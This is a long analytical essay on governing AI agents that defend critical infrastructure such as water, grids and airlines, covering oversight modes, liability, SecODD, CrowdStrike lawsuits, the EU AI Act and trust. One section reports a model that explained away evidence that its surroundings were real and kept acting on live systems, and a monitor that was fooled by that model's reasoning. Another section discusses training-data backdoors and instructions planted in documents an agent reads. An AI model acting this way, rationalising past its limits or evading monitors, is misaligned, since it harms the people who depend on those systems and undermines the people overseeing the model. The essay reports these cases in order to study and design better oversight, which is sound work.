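- **Fully automatic:** for tasks with fixed safety limits, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds.
- **Human supervision:** for steady operation and predicting maintenance.
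- **Human approval:** for steps where an error could do major harm, such as restoring or reconfiguring a service.
- **Human command:** for crises, including cyberwarfare, that force political or ethical choices. People set the goals, limits and points of escalation, and the AI works within them.

They accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. Most of their examples are robots that inspect or maintain infrastructure, and they argue for the scheme without testing it.

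The two documents agree on most cases. The proposal is more useful to a utility that wants to know which actions it may automate, because the guidance's advice to "keep a human in the loop" is the same for a laptop and a reservoir. The guidance is better on what happens when the AI fails. A utility could use the proposal to choose the mode for each action and the guidance to check that the mode still works when the software is down.

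Neither solves the case in which urgency favours full automation but grave consequences favour human approval, as may happen in a cyberattack on a chlorine controller. Sharma and Pursiainen also point out that people's judgement worsens under stress, as their attention narrows and they tolerate less complexity. People are therefore least fit to make decisions in a crisis, when society most wants a human to make them.

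### Whether an agent understands where it is

Matching oversight to consequences works only if the agent can identify them correctly. An agent that mistakes a live plant for a training exercise will treat every action as harmless.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published findings from its investigation of incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as simulated despite plenty of evidence that they were real.

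When Anthropic later showed the same evidence to other copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It was evidently capable of recognising the evidence, but in the middle of the task it interpreted what it saw in ways that let it continue.

Reminders also became less effective within a few steps. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and inserted a statement of which systems the model could touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the statement came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. A utility should therefore use account permissions to enforce an agent's limits, because a written instruction not to touch the dosing controller may become less effective as the agent works.

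These models were attacking in a test, without the usual safeguards, and had been told, falsely, that nothing was real. A defensive agent has a different job and, ideally, accurate instructions. Newer Claude models also did better in a simulation of the incident, taking such actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The finding therefore doesn't give an error rate for defenders, but it makes it more plausible that an agent that decided early on that the contractor was an intruder would explain away the work order, the phone number and the faulty sensor in turn.

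One type of monitoring software that Anthropic tested missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A tired engineer asked to approve an agent's action at 2:15 a.m. could make the same mistake after reading the agent's fluent explanation. Showing the engineer the work order and sensor readings before the agent's conclusion would be safer.

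### Acting first on small things

An attractive compromise is to let software take fast, reversible steps on its own but make it wait for approval before serious ones. The table shows how this would work for the 2:10 login at the hypothetical water utility.

| Step | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the contractor's session | The software, at once. An engineer reviews it within 20 minutes | The pause continues and the software calls the next person |
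| Refuse any chlorine dose outside fixed limits | A simple rule in separate equipment, with no AI | The rule keeps working |
| Lock every contractor's account | The engineer | The accounts stay open |
| Restart the dosing controller | The plant operator, after checking the water | The controller keeps running within the fixed limits |
| Stop treatment and supply the town from the reservoir | The software, but a manager must confirm within four hours | The utility follows a rule that a public body approved beforehand |

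The last row applies only when the reservoir is full. If it were empty, the same step would need approval, so a sensible rule has to depend on the state of the plant as well as the action.

This arrangement gives supporters of automation most of what the evidence justifies. The fast harms they can document are the spread of an attack and the wiping of data, and software can often interrupt both by blocking a program or pausing an account. It also lets people concentrate on a few decisions, where human approval has some chance of working.

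Small actions can add up, though. An agent allowed to isolate one workstation without human approval could isolate 40 in an afternoon, each within its authority, and leave control room operators unable to monitor the system. The utility needs a limit on the total number of workstations isolated, and an absolute rule against disconnecting the last working operator display. An attacker who learns the limit might trigger enough false alarms to use it up before the real attack, so reaching the limit should trigger an urgent call to a person, not just stop the agent.

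Automation bias also remains a problem. An engineer who finds a pause already in place may leave it because that feels safer than letting a possible intruder back in. The utility could make the pause expire unless the engineer confirms it, but then an attacker could regain access if the engineer sleeps through the call. Keeping the pause is probably better for one contractor's account, which the town can do without until morning. Letting it expire may be better for a connection that carries a hospital's blood results.

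Some decisions will be urgent, grave and impossible to reverse, and the compromise doesn't help with those. If the chlorine is already rising and the reservoir is empty, the town will lose its water or drink something dangerous before an engineer can respond. A fixed dosing limit would handle that case without anyone, human or AI, having to judge whether the contractor was genuine. Where engineers can't build such a limit, the utility has to choose between a machine's judgement and no judgement, and it should make that choice openly and involve the people who drink the water.

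## Responsibility, liability and the law

Suppose the utility lets software shut down the waterworks, and one night the software does so because of the contractor's login. The contractor was genuine, but the manager who should have confirmed or reversed the shutdown slept through the calls, and the reservoir ran dry at noon. A dialysis patient whose clinic lost its water is now in intensive care. Her family ask who is responsible, a question that could mean four different things.

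When people harmed by an incident ask who is responsible, they may be asking who caused the harm. Someone can do that without being at fault, as when a contractor's login is one of the causes. They may be asking who is to blame, meaning who acted wrongly given what they knew or should have known. They may be asking who owes them compensation, which doesn't always depend on blame. The law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, for example, however careful it was. Or they may want a truthful account of what happened and why anyone thought the risk was acceptable.

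| | Caused the harm? | To blame? | Owes compensation? | Owes an explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | Yes | No | No, it owns nothing | No, though its logs help |
| Contractor | Yes, by logging in | No | No | No |
| Manager on call | Partly, by not answering | Only if answering was realistic | Usually the employer pays | Yes, to an inquiry |
| Utility | Yes, by giving the agent its powers | If it gave them carelessly | Arguably yes, even if it took care | Yes |
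| Vendor | Yes, by supplying the model | If it ignored known faults | Depends on the law | Yes |

These are moral judgements, and a court might disagree with several of them. But keeping the columns separate prevents the common mistake of concluding that nobody owes the family anything because nobody did anything wrong.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows, with a fifth step that the conclusion needs:

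1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines learn from experience and change how they act while in use.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do in a new situation.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for it.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.
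6. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas could not close.

The second step doesn't apply well to some security products. Many vendors train a model, freeze it and replace it with a new version months later, so they can test the version that customers will use. The third step still holds in a weaker form, because a vendor that has tested a frozen language model on thousands of alerts may still be surprised by how it handles the next one.

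The best reply is that the utility knew its agent could close the works, even though it could not have known that the agent would do so on that particular night. Someone at the utility had given the agent an account with that power. People who deploy a system remain answerable for the authority they gave it, much as an employer can be liable for a driver's crash without having foreseen it. Unpredictability is also a poor excuse when the utility knew about it beforehand, because it is reasonable to give an agent less power when its behaviour is harder to predict.

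This reply works better for compensation and explanation than for blame. Suppose the utility tested the agent thoroughly, limited its powers, consulted the town and kept a backup supply for the clinic, and the agent still made a bizarre mistake on the day the backup failed. Blaming the utility would be scapegoating. Matthias seems right that some harm will be nobody's fault, but this was already true of storms and of operations that go wrong under careful surgeons. Having the hospital bill paid matters more to the patient than having someone to blame.

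A different responsibility gap can arise when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, as when the five hospitals closed their emergency departments at once. Replacing learning machines with predictable ones would not close this gap. Somebody has to be responsible for the combined effect, and the regional health authority is the obvious candidate.

### Blaming the person nearest the controls

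Human operators can also get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure largely beyond their control, which protects the reputation of the technology. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

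In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal accident investigators found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

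The driver had some control and failed to use it, so Elish's idea does not excuse everyone who supervises a machine. The case better illustrates how unevenly blame can fall, since Uber's managers had more power than the driver to prevent this type of accident, but only the driver was convicted.

Requiring human approval could put security analysts in the same position. In Bono's trial, analysts were much more likely to miss an attack when the AI had labelled it harmless. If a company installs such a tool, gives analysts too little time to check its verdicts and then dismisses one for approving a bad recommendation, it is punishing that person for an error it should have expected. It is fair to blame an approver who had the information, time, training and authority to decide differently. If any of these was missing, the people who designed the arrangement deserve more of the blame.

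Fault is harder to assign when the manager was asleep. Most of it is the utility's if the same person was on call for the fourteenth night in a row, but the manager's if he or she had switched the phone off to avoid being disturbed. Nobody can tell which happened without records of who was on duty and who called whom.

### SecODD

Kang and colleagues designed SecODD largely to produce such records. The name comes from the operational design domain (ODD) of a self-driving car, the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather. A Security ODD likewise defines when a defensive agent may act. It is a set of permitted combinations:

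ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for types of asset, such as laptops or accounts, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for defensive actions. The symbol ⊆ means the organisation authorises only some of the possible combinations. An agent might be allowed to isolate a test machine on a normal working day but not a customer-facing server during a software upgrade. In Kang and colleagues' example, the agent may never revoke every account in the organisation, and it can only advise when it lacks up-to-date information about planned changes.

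At any moment the agent is in one of four control states:

| State | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| s0, advisory | Propose an action and wait for a person to approve it |
| s1, reversible | Act by itself if staff can undo the action within a set time |
| s2, high-impact | Take serious actions that people authorised beforehand and must review afterwards |
| s3, halt | Nothing beyond a minimum needed to limit risk |

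An alarm, an override or a failed integrity check on an update can change the agent's state. A qualified operator must be able to halt it through at least two independent channels, so that an attacker who blocks one cannot keep it running.

#### Measuring whether a person could have stepped in

SecODD treats human oversight as a probability:

P_int = the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within the time allowed, given its state and the time of day.

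Suppose an action becomes hard to undo after five minutes. If the engineer on call responded within five minutes in 19 of 20 daytime drills but only 14 of 20 at night, P_int is about 0.95 by day and 0.7 by night. These estimates are much more informative than a policy stating that "a human supervises the agent". They are probably too high, because in a real attack the attacker may have cut off the phones or filled the engineer's screen with false alarms.

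After an incident, an auditor combines three findings about an action into an accountability score:

**L = α × (1 if the action was outside the authorised set, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (1 if the organisation broke the evidence conditions, otherwise 0)**

Policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. A higher L means the organisation using the agent bears more responsibility. Kang and colleagues stress that L is for structuring an investigation, not for calculating damages.

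The last term depends on seven conditions, which they call the Mitigation Safe Harbor. An organisation meets them if it has:

1. a versioned record of the authorised set, with a list of forbidden actions
2. authorisation beforehand for high-impact actions, and human review within a fixed time
3. independent evaluation, including simulated attacks and trials in which the agent runs without affecting the live system
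4. logs that reveal tampering and cover the inputs, software versions, scores, commands and overrides
5. safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline
6. several working ways to override the agent, and regular rehearsals of overriding it and undoing its actions
7. reports to an official registry within 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days of an incident.

Meeting all seven conditions would be evidence that an organisation took due care but, despite the name, would not give it legal immunity. The fifth condition could conflict with the gradual updates that CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 outage, unless the vendor sets a deadline that leaves time for them.

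#### A false alarm during a migration

Kang and colleagues apply the scheme to an invented case. An agent in the reversible state sees a program renaming large numbers of files on a critical server, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the server's software uses. But the program was carrying out an approved migration, and customers lose a service.

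The audit finds that the action was outside the authorised set, because the organisation had not included the migration period in it. The other checks pass. The logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time, and staff had rehearsed how to undo the isolation. With invented weights of α = 5, β = 3 and γ = 2, and P_int at 0.95, the score is

L = 5 × 1 + 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0 = 5.15.

Most of this comes from the failure to tell the agent about the migration, so the deploying organisation bears the most responsibility. Kang and colleagues also assign some to the supplier, whose product was too sensitive to changes in its data, and to the infrastructure provider that delivers the logs. Until someone fixes the problem, the agent should be limited to giving advice whenever it has no information about planned changes. It should also need two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates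 anything.

In a second, worse invented case, clocks drift apart during maintenance, so the one-time codes that staff use to log in stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes every account in the organisation before it alerts anyone. If P_int was only 0.1, the same weights give 5 + 2.7 = 7.7. Kang and colleagues would, by default, remove the agent's power to revoke every account.

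Both cases are thought experiments with no data from a working security team, and the passes and failures follow from what Kang and colleagues assumed about each case. They acknowledge that organisations would have to calibrate the weights and thresholds on real systems. The definition of the high-impact state gives freezing a critical system's software account as an example, but in the migration case the agent does this in the reversible state, which suggests that auditors could also disagree about basic classifications. The classification matters because SecODD demands formal authorisation and proof of financial responsibility for high-impact agents, but not for reversible ones.

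#### Are good records enough?

Full records would help the people who lost the service in the migration case. Without logs, they could not show that the agent had made a mistake or that its owner had forgotten to tell it about the migration. Investigators at the smaller Polish heating plant had to work without the controllers' logs. Good records also protect the nearest operator, who can use them to show that the system allowed 40 seconds for a decision.

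But L does not account for harm, so it would be 5.15 whether the server held a canteen menu or a hospital's blood results. The organisation also writes the authorised set itself. If it had permitted isolation at any time, including during migrations, the same mistake would have scored 0.15 and the customers would have lost just as much. Independent evaluation might not catch this, because SecODD calls for tests within the declared set but not for a judgement on whether that set is too broad.

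SecODD's exceptions are a further weakness. An organisation can temporarily widen the agent's powers when there are strong signs of ransomware and recent evidence that the systems involved can be trusted. In the migration case, the strong signs of ransomware were false, so a false alarm could allow the action that the normal rules forbid.

Good records are therefore only part of justice. They can give the people harmed an explanation if someone shares them, but SecODD requires reports only to a registry. Records also help to assign blame, but they do not compensate anyone, and an agent in the reversible state needs no proof that its owner could pay compensation. In British law on self-driving cars, one of the models that Kang and colleagues cite, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to compensate the injured person first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as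 the manufacturer. A utility could likewise promise to compensate its customers first, so that the dialysis patient would not have to wait for an audit to determine which of three companies was at fault.

### Four principles for energy systems

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) takes a public policy approach to the problem, with smart electricity grids as its main example. It describes a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system has to act faster than people can authorise it. People then have to control the system through limits they set in advance. Protective relays already work this way, but an AI agent also chooses among several responses.

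They propose four principles:

- **Bounded autonomy:** the operator declares which actions the agent may take, which equipment it may never alter, how long its actions may last without a person's renewal, and what happens if it fails.
- **Escalation thresholds:** the agent must ask a person or reduce its own powers when an action becomes too risky or too uncertain, lasts too long, or affects too many outsiders.
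- **Auditability:** independent reviewers can reconstruct each decision from protected logs.
- **Cross-border coordination:** neighbouring operators agree on notifications, terms and acceptable automatic actions.

The first and third principles closely resemble SecODD's authorised set and evidence conditions. SecODD requires a measured probability, so it better establishes whether a person could really have intervened. The escalation rule protects outsiders better because effects on them alone can stop the agent, however confident it is. The time limit is also valuable because it prevents an agent that isolated a workstation at 2:10 from leaving it isolated until Monday just because nobody had looked.

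Suppose a grid agent must have at least 90% confidence to act alone and may not affect more than 1,000 customers of a neighbouring network. It has 97% confidence that an intruder is sending commands to a substation, but isolating the substation could cut off 4,000 customers across the border. Under the second principle, it must ask a person or choose a milder action. Yet Yazdinejad and colleagues argue for machine-speed defence partly because a grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. When outsiders have the most at stake, their rule therefore brings back the delay they want to avoid.

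The fourth principle partly solves this problem. If the two grid operators have already agreed that either may isolate this substation for up to two minutes, the agent can act at once, and someone has at least represented the people across the border. Without an agreement, it is probably right to accept the delay rather than let one country's software cut power to another country's homes.

The first principle also has a loophole. The agent may never alter protective relays or a controller's safety logic, "except under emergency authority". A serious attack is likely to count as an emergency, so operators would need to specify who can declare one, and the agent should not be able to.

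Yazdinejad and colleagues regard fully agentic defence as largely conceptual, and they illustrate their principles with a simplified scenario instead of a trial. They suggest useful measures for a later trial, including how often the agent escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should. They say accountability is distributed among designers, vendors, deployers and operators. That description is accurate, but people who lose power also need to know which of the four to contact.

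### Suing CrowdStrike

Lawsuits over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 have tested who can recover losses from a security vendor, and which losses they can recover. Ordinary software caused that outage, so the courts in these cases have not had to decide who is liable for an AI's decisions. A company sued over its AI security agents could still use many of CrowdStrike's arguments.

After a CrowdStrike update crashed its computers, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, which affected 1.3 million passengers and cost the airline more than $500 million, according to the travel blog View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging that the company barely tested the update and installed it without consent. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame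 Delta's slow recovery on its old IT systems and its refusal of their help. These accounts are compatible, because CrowdStrike could be to blame for the crash and Delta for some of the days of disruption that followed.

Delta's contract with CrowdStrike limits CrowdStrike's liability and caps damages, according to NBC Philadelphia. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Delta was trying to get around those terms. It also relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, which generally prevents a business from suing for negligence to recover purely financial losses that a contract already covers.

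In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass but dismissed others, including product liability, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was at fault.

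Gross negligence means failing to take even slight care. It is much harder to prove than an ordinary mistake, but Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse it. Even so, according to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. If that is right, Delta could prove liability and still recover only a fraction of its loss.

The two sides in the case were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported to investors on the quarter ending in April 2026. No verdict or settlement appears to have been made public by early December. In the same filing, CrowdStrike reported about $18 million in expenses from the outage and related matters for the quarter, after insurance. It described its settlement offers to certain customers as immaterial in amount and entirely covered by insurance. Customers' own insurance may be less dependable. In July 2026, one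 of United Airlines' insurers asked a federal court to rule that it owed the airline nothing for losses from the outage (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

#### The passengers

Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so the liability cap in its contracts did not bind them. They sued for negligence and public nuisance. Their losses included replacement flights, hotels and missed work, and one passenger reported anxiety, chest pains and headaches.

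A federal judge dismissed the passengers' case in June 2025 because of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which prevents states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025) that the Act can also protect an airline's suppliers, even those that serve other industries. The passengers had argued that airlines relied heavily on CrowdStrike to run essential systems, and the judge took this as evidence that their claims concerned airline services. He also reasoned that liability on this scale would lead security vendors to change what they offered airlines and to charge them more.

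In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the decision without giving reasons. The passengers then asked all the court's judges to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Passengers suing Delta itself have done somewhat better. In January 2026, a judge allowed them to pursue some previously dismissed claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

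View from the Wing considers CrowdStrike's legal argument stronger, but doubts that it makes sense for Delta to be able to sue when its passengers cannot. The result is morally backwards, because Delta chose CrowdStrike, negotiated a contract and could have bought backup systems, while the passengers could do none of these things. The judge's point about higher prices is a reason for caution, since customers would eventually pay for the vendor's liability. But spreading the cost over every ticket may be fairer than leaving it with the people who were flying that day.

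The 1978 Act covers only airlines, so it would not stop a patient or a water customer from suing a security vendor, but other obstacles might. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on four other batches it could have melted while the power was off. Courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses because one cut cable can affect thousands of them. Under that approach, a person injured by a false shutdown has a much better claim than a laundry that loses a day's business.

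#### What a cap does to people who never signed it

A contractual cap on a vendor's liability can indirectly hurt people outside the contract. Suppose a vendor charges a water utility £100,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. The vendor's faulty model then shuts down the waterworks, and the town's businesses lose £2 million. If the utility compensates them, it can recover at most £100,000 from the vendor, and the rest comes from the utility's owners or its customers' water bills.

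The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to be careful. If £150,000 of extra testing would have prevented the closure, it was an excellent investment for the town but a poor one for a vendor with £100,000 at stake, unless the vendor feared losing customers.

Vendors have a serious argument for capping their liability. One bad update could bankrupt a company with thousands of customers, leaving all of them without protection or compensation. Unlimited liability might also make products too expensive for small hospitals. These are good reasons for some limit, but a limit based on the fees a customer pays is unrelated to the harm. A utility that lets a product control its pumps could insist on a much higher cap for physical shutdowns and require the vendor to insure against them.

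A 2024 EU directive on product liability removes this problem for some victims. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes that person. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not a passenger's hotel bill or a laundry's lost business. It comes close to answering Matthias in the dialysis patient's case, because it can require a vendor to pay for a defective product even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

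### The EU AI Act and the cybersecurity line

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate people afterwards. The Act's heaviest duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, design for human oversight, record events and test for accuracy. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

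Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This category is narrower than the usual meaning of critical infrastructure. It would not cover Colonial's petrol pipeline or a hospital's office network.

Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation, narrows the category further: components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". Its examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. So an AI that monitors pressure in the town's water mains is probably high-risk, but one that watches the utility's network for intruders probably isn't.

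Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if their makers later change the design significantly.

#### For the exemption

Most security tools, such as spam filters and malware scanners, don't control physical equipment. Applying rules written for equipment that can injure people to these tools would bring little benefit, and the paperwork could delay changes that vendors need to make within hours. If compliance made AI defences more expensive, small water companies might do without them, which would leave their customers more exposed to attack.

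Other EU laws also apply. The NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. Regulators could reasonably want to avoid covering the same product three times. But these laws focus mostly on keeping attackers out and cover much less of the harm a defender's false alarm can do.

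#### Against it

When software shuts down a waterworks, customers lose their water whether the software was looking for a leak or an intruder. It is hard to see why a fire alarm controller in a data centre needs strict oversight when a security agent that can switch off the same data centre does not.

The wording leaves room for a stricter reading. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component to include one whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and an agent that can wrongly cut off a town's water seems to fit. That definition is in a binding article, while recitals only help to interpret the articles. The word "solely" in the recital also suggests a way to reconcile the two. Software that detects intruders and isolates laptops is solely for cybersecurity, but software that can also stop treatment or close a valve controls a physical process, even if it is responding to an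 attack.

This seems the better reading because it makes the duties depend on what the tool has the power to do. It also holds the right party responsible. If a vendor sold an agent for office networks only and a utility connected it to the dosing controller, the utility would have to answer for the authority it had added. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

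Some tools would still be hard to classify. An agent with no access to the pumps could force operators to close the plant by isolating the workstation with the only working display of the chlorine level. A vendor could put a conventional controller between its agent and the valve and argue that the AI only sends requests. That argument is weak if the controller approves every request, but stronger if it enforces its own limits on pressure and dosing, which would also make the plant safer.

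The European Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act. Guidelines can help classify systems by giving examples, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A water utility that buys an AI agent before the court rules would be wise to treat any power to stop a physical process as high-risk, since its customers face the same danger whatever the court decides.

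Even if the system were classified as high-risk, those customers would get little information. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but excludes critical infrastructure from that right. Operators also register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. Some secrecy about thresholds is reasonable, but it is much harder to justify not telling a family afterwards that software closed the works, who had given it that power, and why nobody reopened them for ten hours.

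## Trust in automated protection and in digital services

When a utility won't tell a family why its software shut down the waterworks, other residents may lose trust in the utility too. Some may boil water that is already safe, ignore the next warning or demand that the utility remove the software. Whether these reactions are mistaken depends on how much the utility deserved their trust.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

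To rely on something is to plan on its working, as a person does with an alarm clock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers consider trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, though they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier thought it was an expectation of goodwill, which would explain why a friend can betray someone but a clock can only disappoint them.

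Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the other party, roughly that it is competent and willing to do a task. Residents can therefore trust a utility that has been falsifying its water tests, or distrust one that has never harmed anybody. Trust also usually concerns a particular task, so residents might reasonably trust a utility to purify the water but not to admit its mistakes.

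Automated protection involves three relationships of trust. Operators may trust security software to tell intruders from contractors. Residents may trust the water service to supply safe water and give honest warnings. Citizens may trust regulators and the government to make sure the utility is run properly. One incident can affect the three differently. If a full reservoir keeps the taps running during a shutdown caused by a false alarm, the operators may lose all confidence in the software while the residents never hear about it.

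Lost trust, often listed among the harms of a security failure, is a harm only if the trust was deserved. If a town's water is safe and a badly handled false alarm makes 5,000 families switch to bottled water, they are paying for something they don't need. If the utility had been hiding failed safety tests, the same switch would protect them, and a campaign to win back their trust without fixing the water would make them worse off. Distrust can also create the problem people fear, as when drivers expecting a fuel shortage in 2021 bought enough petrol to worsen it.

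Too much trust is also dangerous. Residents who assume the water supply will never fail keep no water at home, a dialysis clinic may decide not to install a backup tank, and operators may accept the software's decisions without checking them.

### The case for monitored reliance

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019), in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that organisations should often use AI for cybersecurity but should not trust it. By trust they mean delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party does it. Reliance keeps some control, above all the power to stop. This isn't Baier's definition, but it fits the common observation that the more closely people monitor someone, the less they trust that person. The argument runs roughly as follows:

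1. AI can make systems more robust, respond to attacks and help defenders detect threats.
2. Attackers can also take control of the AI, for example by corrupting its training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.
3. These attacks are hard to detect, because the AI may behave normally until the trigger appears and nobody can test every possible input.
4. So a good record doesn't show that the AI will withstand the next attack, or that nobody has already compromised it.
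5. Trust is justified only when people can assess how likely the other party is to behave as expected.
6. So trust in AI for cybersecurity is unjustified, and organisations should keep it under control.

As an example of the second step, Taddeo and colleagues cite a study of an AI system for setting drug doses. Adding 8% false data changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. At the waterworks, a backdoor might make the classifier accept any login that contained a certain string of characters, and operators would not be able to detect it from five years of excellent service.

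Taddeo and colleagues propose three requirements. Suppliers should develop their models in house, using data they have collected and checked themselves. They should train the models against simulated attacks. And they should monitor each system continuously by comparing it with a clone that runs in controlled conditions and undergoes regular mock attacks. If the two diverge by more than a set amount, staff get an alert. Smaller businesses might adopt only some of these measures because of the cost, but national infrastructure should meet all three requirements.

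#### Objections

The fourth step is too strong if it covers every kind of mistake. A classifier's record of clearing 3,000 genuine contractors without a false alarm is good evidence of how it treats genuine contractors. The record is weak mainly as evidence of how it would handle deliberate manipulation. An operator might therefore be justified in letting it sort routine logins unsupervised, but not in letting it decide alone whether an attack is under way.

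Comparing the live system with its clone won't expose a backdoor that attackers planted during training, because both copies contain it and will make the same mistake about the same login. The comparison is better at revealing later changes to the live system. In-house development is meant to deal with attacks during training, but a supplier that builds its product on another company's language model can't meet that requirement.

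Monitoring also has to keep up with an attack. If an attack takes 27 seconds, another program has to do the monitoring, and the operator needs a reason to trust that program too. This chain of checks can end with something simple, such as a fixed limit on the chlorine dose, which engineers can test fully, unlike the model it restrains.

Some philosophers object to talk of trusting AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can only rely on it, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reply that trust in AI can be a separate notion from trust between people, one that draws attention to the ethical choices in designing and using AI systems. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely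 on the technology and trust its supplier. This last account is the most useful to a water customer, who can be betrayed by a manager who knowingly leaves a faulty classifier running, but not by the classifier itself.

#### What later work adds

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives four reasons to demand more of AI than of people, even though organisations have always depended on colleagues whose minds nobody can inspect. An employer can question and discipline a colleague who approves a bad change. Audits and meetings developed to suit the pace of human work. An outsider can steer an AI agent by planting instructions in the documents it reads, which is often easier than deceiving a trained employee. People tend to say when they are unsure, while current AI systems write fluently whether or not they have good grounds.

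Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand such an agent and sets out six conditions that would make partial understanding accountable: a limited scope with stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, a visible list of what remains unknown, a practical way to intervene, and upkeep as things change.

The last condition covers a failure that a clone wouldn't reveal. Suppose the utility's software assumes that the maintenance schedule is current, but the link to the schedule breaks on Monday. On Thursday the software treats a contractor as an intruder. A clone with the same information would do the same, because the software's behaviour hasn't changed. The assumption was false for three days before the utility noticed. Dykstra calls this kind of delay invalidation latency and proposes measuring it. The proposal is conceptual and includes worked examples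 but no trial.

### When operators stop using the warning

Disuse means neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, often because it has raised too many false alarms. In August 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill while approaching Guam and 228 people died. The airport had a system to warn controllers about aircraft flying too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it to stop nuisance alarms, so it gave no warning. Investigators mainly blamed the crew but listed the restriction as a contributing factor.

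Experiments have often found that false alarms damage trust and performance more than missed events do, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). But most of these experiments used difficult detection tasks, and a study in which both kinds of mistake were obvious found that the two had similar effects. Trust and performance can also diverge, so a questionnaire alone won't show whether operators still use a system. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) asks operators how much they trust an intrusion detector and also records whether they change their decisions after seeing its advice.

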